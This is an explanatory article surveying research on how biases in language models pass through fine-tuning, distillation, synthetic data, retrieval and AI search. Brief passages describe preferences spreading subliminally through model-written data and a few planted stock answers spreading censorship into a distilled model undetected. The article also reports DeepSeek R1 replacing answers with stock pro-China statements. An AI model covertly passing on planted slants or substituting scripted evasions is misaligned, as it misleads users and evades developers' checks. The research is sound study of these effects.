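Researchers tried to change a pretrained model's bias before fine-tuning by applying a debiasing algorithm, adding random noise, and replacing all the pretrained weights with random numbers. The gaps between men and women after fine-tuning hardly changed. However much debiasing they applied, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she".

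The fine-tuning data explained far more than the pretrained model's bias did. A 10 percent increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in the ratio, while a large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with an increase of only 0.5 percent.

Pretraining still made the bias harder to remove. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, the pretrained model's gaps remained. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found much the same with BERT, a similar model. When they also removed 75 words that BERT associated closely with "he" or "she", the gap shrank in every occupation. A builder can reduce an inherited bias by editing the task data, but has to find the indirect cues as well as the obvious ones.

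### When a bias survives

These results are compatible because a bias survives best when the builder changes little of the model or when the new data have no bearing on the bias. Steed and colleagues retrained a model on a huge number of examples directly relevant to the association they were measuring, so the new data largely replaced what the model had learned before. Salman and colleagues used new data unrelated to the planted bias. Their finding about retraining only the last layer also fits that of Bommasani and colleagues, who found more uniform failures when builders added a thin new layer to a fixed model.

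Many of today's applications change the model even less, because the builder only writes instructions. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested Llama, Falcon and Mistral models on sentences in which "he" or "she" refers to one of two workers. They measured how much more often a model picked each occupation for one pronoun than for the other, and compared this bias in the models' raw predictions with the bias in their answers to question-style prompts. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for every model. For other attributes, it ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

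These correlations show that the pattern of bias persisted, but they don't measure its size. In Llama 3 70B, a simple question prompt reduced the average bias from 22 percent to 10 percent, but didn't change which occupations the model associated with men or women.

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found little transfer partly because they used one measure before fine-tuning and a different one afterwards. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a doctoral thesis from Edinburgh, supports this and reports that the most common measure of bias in pretrained models does not predict bias in the finished application. This is a good objection to studies that rely on correlations alone, but it does not explain the experiment with random weights, in which the gaps persisted although no pretrained bias was left.

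Post-training is an adaptation too, and it seems to preserve stereotypes better than political positions. Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations above 0.98 between the gender biases of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Falcon. But *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that post-training moved the geopolitical preferences of six of seven open model families towards the developer's home country or region. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports mostly small or moderate effects on political questions, but also some reversals, such as two Llama models changing their positions on a question about stay-at-home parenting.

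A bias can also disappear from a model's answers to direct questions but remain elsewhere. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes research in which models showed little overt prejudice when a prompt named a person's race, but substantial bias when the text was in African American English. Similarly, *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and concludes that post-training left the model's partisan structure intact. If so, a builder's fine-tuning might bring back a slant that the developer's tests no longer detect.

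### How 200 economics questions shifted a model

A builder can also add a slant by accident. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry, academic prose. One version of the answers favoured free markets and low public spending, another leaned left, and a third was balanced. The answers named no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation checks for fine-tuning data.

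The researchers then gave the models about 500 prompts on other subjects, from criminal justice to people's habits with technology. A language model scored each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores further left. For each prompt,

shift = (average score after fine-tuning) − (average score before).

The shifts below are averages across ten political and cultural categories that the training data did not cover.

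| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice stressing structural causes | 50 | +0.152 |

The last three datasets resemble what a company might use. The business questions covered topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts. The workplace answers covered hiring, performance reviews and conflicts between colleagues, and they moved the model nearly as far left as the left-leaning economics did. Even a preference for country music moved the model right, while a preference for pop, indie and hip-hop moved it left. Scores barely changed on a control set, with questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

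GPT-4.1 moved to the right after training on balanced answers, perhaps because it had started left of centre. A builder who wants to preserve a model's existing lean therefore can't rely on balanced data.

Graham and colleagues also tested whether prompting alone would produce the effect by putting five of the training examples into the original model's instructions. This reproduced most of the shift on economics questions, but usually much less on other subjects, and very little there when the examples were right-leaning. A builder could use this as a quick test of which direction fine-tuning will shift a model, but it would underestimate the size of the shift.

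Three other judges gave almost the same pattern of scores, so the effect does not depend on one model's judgement. Its size is less certain. On a separate set of opinion-survey questions scored without a judge, the model moved from +0.05 to +0.07 after training on left-leaning economics answers and to +0.01 after training on right-leaning ones, staying close to neutral. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, shifted less than GPT-4.1 on the researchers' own measure, by +0.09 and −0.04. Claude Opus 4 wrote each set of answers from a viewpoint the researchers chose, so the experiment does not measure how often real company data lean enough to shift a model.

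The researchers do not know why training on one subject changes a model's answers on others. Their best guess is that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then behaves like that person on other subjects. For example, a model trained to sound like a snobbish lover of classical music moved politically right on some subjects and left on the environment. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, which used openly liberal and conservative conversations, found that the shifts faded as questions became less related to the training data but still affected a later task involving gender bias.

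Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data helped only partly. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original in all ten categories, while the right-leaning model still differed in two. Builders who fine-tune a model therefore need to test it on subjects unrelated to their business, which few would have an obvious reason to do.

### Bias in data that models write

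Companies often use a model to write training examples because human-written ones are scarce or expensive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested what happens when those examples are biased. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to write text with various gender and cultural biases, then fine-tuned the same model on datasets in which this text made up 5 to 50 percent.

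At every proportion, the model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was larger for men. The gaps grew when the researchers repeated the cycle of writing and training.

Li and colleagues introduced most of these biases deliberately, which limits how far their results apply to ordinary synthetic data. But they also had the model write biographies without any gender cues in its instructions and without balancing the sexes, and those biographies produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. When 10 or 20 percent of the data was culturally biased, the model improved at tasks only loosely related to the bias, such as general hate-speech detection, but got worse at directly related ones, such as detecting misogyny. An overall accuracy score could therefore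 rise while the model became less fair.

Distillation from another company's model raises the same problem, and reading the data may not reveal it. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes an experiment in which a copy of GPT-4.1 told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second copy picked up the preference by training on them. This worked only when both were the same model. In the paper's later experiments, normal-looking text passed favourable feelings towards Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin between different families of models. These transfers were deliberate, so they show only that a preference can spread this way.

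### What DeepSeek R1 leaves out

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025. R1 is a good test of inheritance because its slant is unusually easy to recognise. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run the model privately or build on it.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) used an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet to help compile a list of 96 sensitive subjects, then put 30 questions on each to R1. It suppressed every answer on 66 subjects and more than 90 percent of answers on 86. It suppressed fewer answers on the Dalai Lama (77 percent) and the Great Leap Forward (67 percent). In a larger collection of 10,030 English questions that R1 suppressed but three American models did not flag as harmful, the most common subjects included China's foreign relations,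 Taiwan and the Communist Party.

R1 seldom refused outright. In 97 percent of the suppressed answers in the larger collection, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed almost all of these answers.

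Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, reported much lower rates than Naseh and colleagues. They gave R1 646 prompts in Chinese, and it didn't answer 12 of them. On another 72, about 11 percent, its reasoning mentioned the subject but its final answer omitted every keyword. Much of the difference probably comes from how Qiu and colleagues defined suppression, because their definition would not count a stock statement that mentions Taiwan. They also asked for comment on a broader range of social issues, including technology and the environment, where they found no suppression.

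Some of R1's omissions come from filters outside the model. Four of the prompts in that study produced only an error message from DeepSeek's online service. Running the weights on one's own computer avoids that sort of filter, but Naseh and colleagues found that the stock statements and refusals remained, because DeepSeek had trained them into the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders usually cannot separate the two causes when a company keeps its weights secret. It also describes versions of R1 that other groups have retrained to answer political questions while keeping most of its abilities, so a builder who starts from R1 does not have to accept its omissions.

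Models related to R1 suppressed far fewer of the 10,030 questions than R1 did. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, suppressed about 13 percent. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since Naseh and colleagues chose the questions because R1 suppressed them, but it suggests that much of the behaviour came from R1's own training. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models, using about 800,000 examples and starting from Qwen and Llama models. The distilled models suppressed between 0.15 and 0.30 percent. R1's censorship almost disappeared in these official versions, although Ko cites the work by Naseh and colleagues as evidence that it passes to distilled models.

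The most likely explanation is that the distillation data contained very few suppressed answers. Naseh and colleagues tested how many would pass the suppression on by training Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 typical reasoning examples and adding some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 10 stock answers added, the new model suppressed its answers to 82 percent of other questions about Taiwan. With 30, the figure was 95.5 percent, and some of the behaviour spread to other sensitive Chinese subjects. Scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

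## How retrieved documents combine with the model's own slant

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes what a model reads before it answers and leaves its weights alone, unlike fine-tuning and distillation. If someone asks a RAG system whether the government should raise the minimum wage, software called a retriever searches a collection of documents for the best matches, ranks them, and puts the top few in the model's context (the text it reads) along with the question. The model then uses them to write an answer. A slant can enter through the collection, the search, the ranking or the model, and these slants can reinforce or offset one another.

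### Slant in the collection and the search

A few one-sided documents can shift the answers even if everything in them is accurate. Yang, Dong and colleagues (*Factual Yet One-Sided*, 2026) added such documents to a collection covering 42 contested topics, then asked five questions on each topic. A language model wrote the documents, and two people who checked a sample of 252 concluded that the sources supported the claims in all of them. Answers scored +1 for supporting the proposal in the question, −1 for opposing it and 0 for being neutral.

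With the original collection, the answers averaged +0.04. When supporting documents made up 6.4 percent of the material arguing about a topic, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged +0.12, and at 18.9 percent it averaged +0.37. Opposing documents moved its average to −0.13 and −0.33. Models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot shifted in the same directions. The effect was large partly because the added documents ranked well in retrieval. At the highest concentration, supporting documents filled an average of 1.7 of the five places in the context. Ordinary one-sided articles may match the questions less closely and so have less effect.

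The search can add a slant even when the collection is balanced. Most modern retrievers convert the question and each document into lists of numbers, then return the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Politically loaded wording changes those numbers. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six retrievers on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and right on each story. They wrote pairs of questions about the same story. One question might ask how a higher minimum wage would help low-income workers, and the other what it would cost small businesses. For the top ten articles, they calculated

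lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10.

All six retrievers returned articles that leaned towards the side the question came from, but the gap between paired questions was small, at 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so even the largest gap amounts to one replacement in every four or five pairs. The gap was larger with real questions from Reddit, at 0.07 to 0.20, but liberals and conservatives there also ask about different subjects, which may explain some of the increase.

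### How models weigh conflicting documents

The order and repetition of retrieved documents affect a model's answer, as does their content. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 web documents that argue about them. Earlier documents influenced the answers more than later ones. Naphade then gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers. The models changed their answers in 63 to 68 percent of cases when the documents were distinct, and in 70 to 77 percent when they were paraphrases of a single document. A press release that many websites have reworded could therefore influence an answer more than several independent reports. When an answer did change, however, it took more paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2 on average) than distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5).

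A model's explanation is a poor guide to which document most affected its decision. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each one in turn to check. The model was right on only 26 percent of questions.

It is unclear whether larger models stick more firmly to their initial views. Naphade reports that they do, based on ten Llama and Qwen models. However, the fitted curve falls by only about a third between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters and explains less than half of the variation. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse on political questions within the Llama 3.1 family, where the 405-billion-parameter model responded more to a retrieved document than the 8-billion-parameter one.

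A model's own views can affect the answer more when the retrieved documents don't settle the question. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of models as sources of political information, reports that models read positions into vague evidence and often choose one side when evidence is contradictory. On German cases, GPT and Qwen models often followed the first passage. That passage also tended to match the party's original position, so either passage order or the models' prior knowledge could explain the result. Irrelevant passages made little difference. Overall, neutrality was a smaller problem than faithfulness to the evidence.

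### A formula for the combined slant

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a simple approximation. The slant of the answers is roughly a constant plus a weighted sum of the slants at each position in the ranking:

*R* = *c* + *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*E*ₖ.

- *R* is the slant of the answers: the number of right-leaning answers minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of questions. It runs from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right), and a refusal counts as zero.
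- *k* is the number of documents in the context.
- *E*ₚ is the slant of the documents at position *p*, averaged over all the questions. It is +1 if every question gets a right-leaning document there, −1 if every question gets a left-leaning one, and 0 if they are evenly split.
- *w*ₚ is the weight of position *p*, or how much *R* changes when *E*ₚ rises by 1.
- *c* is the slant that remains when the documents at every position are evenly split. It combines the model's own slant with a residual that the documents' slants do not explain.

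For example, take a system that retrieves three documents per question, with the invented values *c* = −0.20, *w*₁ = 0.40, *w*₂ = 0.20 and *w*₃ = 0.10. If every question gets a right-leaning document first and two left-leaning ones after it, then

*R* = −0.20 + 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.10 = −0.10.

| First document | Second document | Third document | Predicted *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Left | Left | −0.10 |
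| Left | Left | Right | −0.70 |
| Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split | −0.20 |
| Right | Left | Evenly split | 0.00 |

The top two rows use the same mix of documents in a different order. If the model never refuses, it picks the left-leaning answer 55 percent of the time with one order and 85 percent with the other. The evenly split documents do not change the constant, so the system still leans left.

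To estimate the weights, Zhao and colleagues controlled the slant at each position by choosing a right-leaning document with probability *m*, which gives an average slant of 2*m* − 1. With three documents, they tried four values of *m* at each position, or 4³ = 64 combinations. They ran the questions with each combination, measured *R* and fitted the formula by linear regression. They did this for four open models, two kinds of bias (political and gender) and three document counts (two, three and five), or 24 settings in total.

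By the paper's count, the formula predicted the slant for unseen combinations in 17 of the 24 settings. It did well on politics, where it explained 90 to 99 percent of the variation and had an average error of 0.03 to 0.08. It did worst on gender with Gemma 2 and five documents, where it explained 40 percent, perhaps because Gemma refused so many questions. On politics, Llama and Gemma gave more weight to the first documents, while Qwen weighted them more evenly.

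The experiment's design suited a simple formula. The documents were short political statements, and the model had to choose between two similar statements, with instructions to choose from the context. In a longer answer, a model can use part of a document, qualify it or combine it with another, so a sum of separate contributions may describe the result less well.

### What balanced documents do to a slanted model

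Zhao and colleagues also ran ordinary retrieval on their political collection, which contained equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Retrieval greatly reduced the slant of Llama and Qwen, the two models that leaned furthest left. The scores of Mistral and Gemma moved slightly further left because, without documents, these models declined most of the questions, and each refusal pulled their scores towards zero. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered gives the lean among its answers alone.

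| Model | Score without documents (refused) | Score with five documents (refused) | Lean among answers, without and with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 (0%) | −0.25 (0%) | −0.72 and −0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 (0%) | −0.42 (0%) | −0.80 and −0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.225 (65.5%) | −0.365 (4.5%) | −0.65 and −0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 (89%) | −0.135 (33.5%) | −0.91 and −0.20 |

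By this measure, all four models moved closer to neutral. Gemma's starting figure is uncertain because it answered only 22 of the 200 questions, and those 22 may not have been typical.

These results also show that the constant *c* differs from the model's own slant. The retriever leaned slightly left (−0.12), so if a document only added its slant to the model's, Llama with one document would have scored −0.72 or lower. It scored −0.30, so the residual offset more than half of Llama's original slant. The combined slant behaves more like a weighted average than a sum, because documents dilute the model's views as well as adding their own. Kim and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. Their retriever leaned left (−0.43), yet it moved Llama 3.1 8B to the right, from −0.85 to −0.50. In all six of their main models, the combined political score fell between the model's score and the retriever's.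 A builder who wants to know *c* has to test the complete system with balanced documents, because testing the model alone would exaggerate it.

Retrieved documents can also slant the answers of a fairly neutral model. In Zhao and colleagues' gender test, Llama chose men and women almost equally often without documents, scoring −0.07 on a scale where −1 means always choosing the man. With one document retrieved from a collection that contained far more biographies of men than of women, its score fell to −0.80.

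### Which facts reach the answer

Most users read a model's written answers rather than its choices between two statements. Lai and colleagues built PoliFrameQA to test written answers. Its 1,907 questions, including the one about Dan Bishop's election, each come with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Each article must contain enough information to answer the question by itself, so a missing source cannot explain a one-sided answer.

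A language model answered each question three times, from one article at a time, and software split the answers into about 71,400 single facts. Around 47,000 appeared in more than one side's answer. Of the rest, a classifier labelled about 5,200 as informationally biased and 19,200 as neutral. Lai and colleagues then gave other models all three articles and calculated three measures:

coverage = neutral facts in the answer / neutral facts available,

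bias ratio = biased facts in the answer / all facts in the answer,

selective bias = one side's biased facts in the answer / all of that side's biased facts.

Suppose the left-leaning article supplies two biased facts and the right-leaning article supplies four. An answer with 15 facts includes one of the biased facts from the left-leaning article and two from the right-leaning one. Three of its 15 facts are biased, so its bias ratio is 0.20. Its selective bias is 0.50 for both sides because it reproduces half of each article's biased facts.

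The table gives the selective bias of the four models that Lai and colleagues compared. They left out GPT-4o mini because it had written the reference answers.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Right minus centre, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% | +3.1 (−1.3 to +7.5) |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% | +0.9 (−3.5 to +5.3) |
| TxGemma 9B | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% | +2.7 (−1.6 to +7.2) |
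| DeepSeek 7B | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 (−2.7 to +6.1) |

The models clearly pass biased facts into their answers, reproducing about half or more of those from every side. The evidence that they favour one side is much weaker than the abstract suggests in saying that they "selectively amplify bias from certain political leanings". All four models reproduced more of the right's biased facts than the centre's, but the gaps are small and every interval includes zero. When Lai and colleagues generated new answers to 100 of the questions, the gap changed direction between runs for two of the three models they retested.

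The order of the articles could also explain any gap. The models always received the left-leaning article first, the centrist one second and the right-leaning one last. If a model attends less to the middle of its context, it will reproduce fewer facts from the centrist article, regardless of that article's politics. Rotating the order would separate the effect of position from the effect of political slant.

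"Amplify" is also a strong word for these results. The same models reproduced 48 to 57 percent of the neutral facts, about the same rate as for the biased ones. Three of the four models reproduced slightly more of the right's biased facts than the left's, so the results don't show a preference for left-leaning facts, even though most assistants lean left on questionnaires.

Lai and colleagues used 500 of the questions to test whether larger or newer models do better. In two families, models roughly ten times larger reproduced more of the biased facts from every side, by 6 to 13 points for Qwen 2.5 and 3 to 8 for Llama 3.1. The larger models' answers were also 34 and 17 percent longer, which may explain some of the increase, though they covered about the same share of the neutral facts.

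Newer models were not consistently less biased. The bias ratio was 0.10 for both Qwen2 7B and Qwen3 8B, but rose from 0.08 in Llama 2 7B to 0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B. The newer Llama reproduced fewer biased facts from each side, but its answers were about half as long, so those facts made up a larger share of the text. In several newer models, biased facts from the centre were the most likely to appear in answers, which is another reason to doubt a general preference for the right over the centre.

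### Telling or training the model to be neutral

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Lai and colleagues tried a short request for neutrality and a longer prompt that defined left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reporting and asked for balance. With the longer prompt, Qwen2's bias ratio fell from 0.10 to 0.07, but its coverage also fell, from 54 to 45 percent. The model reproduced only 2 to 5 points fewer of each side's biased facts, so most of the apparent improvement came with a loss of neutral information.

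Further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) had a larger effect. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Here the better answer was the one with less selective bias. This training cut Qwen2's bias ratio to 0.024, but it also cut coverage to 21 percent, and Lai and colleagues conclude that the model became more neutral mainly by saying less.

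DPO clearly reduced coverage, but its effect on biased facts is unclear. After DPO, Qwen2 supposedly reproduced 64 to 69 percent of each side's biased facts, more than before. Keeping most of the biased facts while dropping most of the neutral ones should raise the bias ratio, but the ratio fell sharply. The selective bias measure leaves out questions for which a side has no biased facts, but it also did so before training, so this exclusion doesn't explain the change. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the low bias ratio is weak evidence that the training worked.

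An instruction also cannot supply arguments that are missing from the context. When Yang and colleagues tested the most one-sided documents, asking the model to weigh both sides reduced the shift only from +0.37 to +0.26 in one direction and from −0.33 to −0.29 in the other.

### Choosing documents to offset the slant

A builder can instead change which documents the model reads. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, FARO (short for fairness-aware retrieval optimisation), looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted slant *R* between −0.1 and +0.1. It gives each candidate document a score for each position:

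score = relevance − (*μ*/*n*) × *w*ₚ × *a*.

Here *a* is +1 for a right-leaning document and −1 for a left-leaning one, *n* is the number of questions, and *μ* sets how strongly to favour one side. With *μ* = 0, only relevance counts. A negative *μ* favours right-leaning documents, most strongly at the positions with the largest weights.

Suppose a left-leaning document has a relevance of 0.80, a right-leaning one has 0.78, and *μ*/*n* is −0.05. At the first position, with the invented weight of 0.40, the right-leaning document scores higher (0.78 + 0.02 = 0.80, against 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78). At the third position, with a weight of 0.10, the left-leaning one scores higher (0.795 against 0.785). For each of 81 values of *μ*, FARO finds the best arrangement for each question. It then keeps the most relevant result that meets the limit.

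The measured political slant was within the limit in 8 of 12 settings. With three documents, Llama's slant went from −0.24 to −0.06, Mistral's from −0.36 to +0.04, and Qwen's from −0.47 to +0.05. Gemma's hardly changed, going from −0.175 to −0.14. The documents lost a little relevance for Llama and more for Qwen, which needed a stronger correction. On a scale from 0 (the least relevant of the 20 candidates) to 1 (the most relevant documents available), Qwen's documents scored 0.81.

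This remedy balances the answers by slanting the documents, so a user who opened the sources behind a left-leaning model's answers would find more from the right, or find those ranked higher. The correction also has to suit the model. Kim and colleagues, who retrained the retriever instead of reordering its results, found that a neutral answer required a retriever leaning 0.53 to the right for Mistral but 0.22 to the left for Gemma 2 27B. If a supplier replaced one model with the other and the builder kept the same retriever, the answers would be slanted again.

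Yang and colleagues' remedy is to balance the retrieved documents, which doesn't require estimating the model's slant. A small classifier labels each document as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system passes on the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and one neutral one. With the most one-sided collections, this quota reduced the shift from +0.37 to +0.15 and from −0.33 to +0.04. Adding the instruction to weigh both sides brought both results to about +0.02. Choosing documents that differed from one another worked less well when the collection was mostly opposing documents, leaving a shift of −0.15, because five differently worded articles can still support the same side.

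The quota also helped when nobody had tampered with the collection. A language model rated the answers' coverage of arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the quota and instruction, up from 4.0, and their accuracy barely changed. But Yang and colleagues chose questions with no widely accepted answer. On a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, a fixed quota would reserve two of the five places for documents that contradict the scientific consensus.

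## What AI search products cite and tell their users

In the retrieval experiments, researchers built the document collections and could change one part of the system at a time. Outsiders cannot do that with a commercial search product, because the company chooses the model, the ranking and the index (the store of web pages the product can search) and shows them only the answers.

A traditional search engine shows a ranked list of links, and the user decides which to open. An AI summary puts a single answer above the links, so users no longer have to choose among them. The company's software also determines which searches get a summary. Users can still open the sources, but many don't. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which Google's summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent.

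### When Google shows a summary

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a custom version of Gemini writes from web pages. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and 13.7 percent produced an Overview. Searches that began with a question word produced one 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for other searches.

Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 7.5 percent of searches about politics and 9.6 percent of those about law and government. Google says it holds summaries back on sensitive topics but doesn't publish its criteria, and health searches produced Overviews at almost twice the average rate. Xu and colleagues see signs of undisclosed editorial discretion. Phrasing may explain part of the gap, since many trending political searches are probably just a name, and two-word searches on any topic produced an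 Overview only 3.4 percent of the time. Someone who asks why fuel prices are rising is therefore much more likely to get a summary than someone who types a politician's name, who will usually get a list of links.

### Whether the summaries use better sources

Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1 by combining ratings from experts and ordinary people. Reuters scores 1.0, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page of results. They had no such advantage over the links at the top of the page, where people pay the most attention.

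| Search results included | Average credibility of Overview sources | Average credibility of search results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The Overview scores vary slightly between rows because each row covers only searches where both the Overview and the results it is compared with include rated sites. The whole page scores badly largely because half of its links lead to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14 percent of the links in Overviews. On average, the Overview's sources are slightly less credible than the first link a user might have opened, but clearly more credible than the full page of results.

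Google says the sources for its AI summaries come from "top web results", but 29.8 percent of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. These domains had slightly higher credibility scores than the cited domains that did appear there (0.757 against 0.724), so they do not seem to lower the quality of the sources. But an auditor who examines only the ordinary search results will miss much of what a summary draws on.

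None of these scores measures political lean. A summary could cite only highly credible sites and still favour one side through its choice among them.

### Whether the summaries match their sources

Xu and colleagues then used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. They found 11.0 percent of the claims unsupported:

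- 7.0 percent did not appear in any cited page that the researchers could read.
- 2.7 percent contradicted a cited page.
- 1.4 percent had cited pages on both sides.

One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Two people checked 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98, so the verdicts seem reliable.

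The 11 percent is probably too high as an estimate of real failures. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media or video sites, which may have supported some of the claims. If every contradicted or missing claim in an Overview that cited such a site were supported, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3 percent. They treat that as a floor, but it still includes some weather claims, for which Google may have used a live forecast that had changed by the time the researchers saved the page. A claim can also be true even if it is missing from the cited pages.

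Political Overviews did better than most, with 93.7 percent of their claims supported, though there were only 162 such Overviews. Summaries were not much more faithful when their sources were credible. Better sources would therefore not fix most of this problem, because the errors arise when the model summarizes the pages.

### Which news outlets AI search cites

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations in answers from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The questions came from users of a website where people compare two AI answers side by side and judge which is better. News outlets received 9 percent of the citations.

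A few outlets received a large share of those news citations, but the most-cited outlet differed by company. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most, Google's cited *The Times of India*'s domain and Perplexity's cited the BBC. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical mix of outlets, pairs of models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. Pairs from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, so switching between them would change the sources very little.

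Ordinary search results are also concentrated on a few sites. Across all kinds of websites, Xu and colleagues found that the five most common sites received 20 percent of the citations in Overviews but 47 percent of the links on the first page of results. Earlier audits of ordinary search engines also found that a few outlets dominate the news results.

The news citations leaned left for all three companies, and low-quality outlets were rare. Yang measured each outlet's lean by the voter registration of the Twitter users who shared it, on a scale from −1 (shared mostly by Democrats) to +1 (shared mostly by Republicans). This measure reflects an outlet's audience, not the content of its articles, so a system that prefers mainstream news will appear to lean left if Democrats share mainstream news more than Republicans do.

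Much of the lean may also come from the news available to search engines. Yang describes a study by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who sent more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to a tool that combined GPT-4o with a news database. The AI tool returned more low-quality articles, but its results were slightly less left-leaning than those from Google News. This smaller lean is hard to explain if the model's own politics are the cause.

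In 1,534 comparisons, neither the lean nor the quality of the cited outlets was significantly associated with which answer users preferred. A company that relies on user ratings to improve its product would therefore get little warning of a slant in its sources.

### Searches before the 2024 elections

The leaning of cited outlets reveals little about which parties and issues a voter sees. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) counted the parties and issues that appeared in search results and chatbot answers before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Their software imitated people searching on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 US counties. It also put questions to Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which in this test could not. The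 queries were neutral, such as "Who should I vote for". The study collected about 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 answers from the language models.

For Europe, the researchers grouped every politician and party in the headlines, web addresses and AI answers into five political families. They compared Google's and ChatGPT's mentions with three baselines: the previous election, current polls and coverage in popular news outlets. Suppose a party has 20 percent in the polls and 15 percent of news mentions, but 35 percent of the mentions on Google. It is overrepresented by 15 points on the first baseline and 20 on the second. (These figures are invented.)

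In the European results, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right most. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it received more mentions than all the other party families combined. Google's results in Germany and Austria were an exception. Damião and colleagues conclude that the search results mentioned the far right more than polls, past votes or news coverage would predict.

In the United States, the search engines mentioned the two parties about equally but differed in which issues they raised. The researchers used voter surveys to classify each issue by which party's supporters cared about it more. Of the Google results that named an issue, 83 percent named one that mattered more to Republicans. Excluding the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the figure was 62 percent. Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo were fairly balanced, though the paper's abstract describes them as favouring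 Democratic issues. Copilot's mix of issues closely resembled Bing's, while ChatGPT raised strongly Republican issues almost twice as often as strongly Democratic ones.

A headline that warns about a far-right party counts the same as one that praises it, and news outlets may write about such parties because they are controversial. This helps to reconcile the results with the questionnaires, on which most models' answers lean left. A model can mention the radical right more than any other group even if its answers oppose the radical right's positions. Mentions can still matter because they affect which parties and issues voters think about.

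### Partisan sites presented as local news

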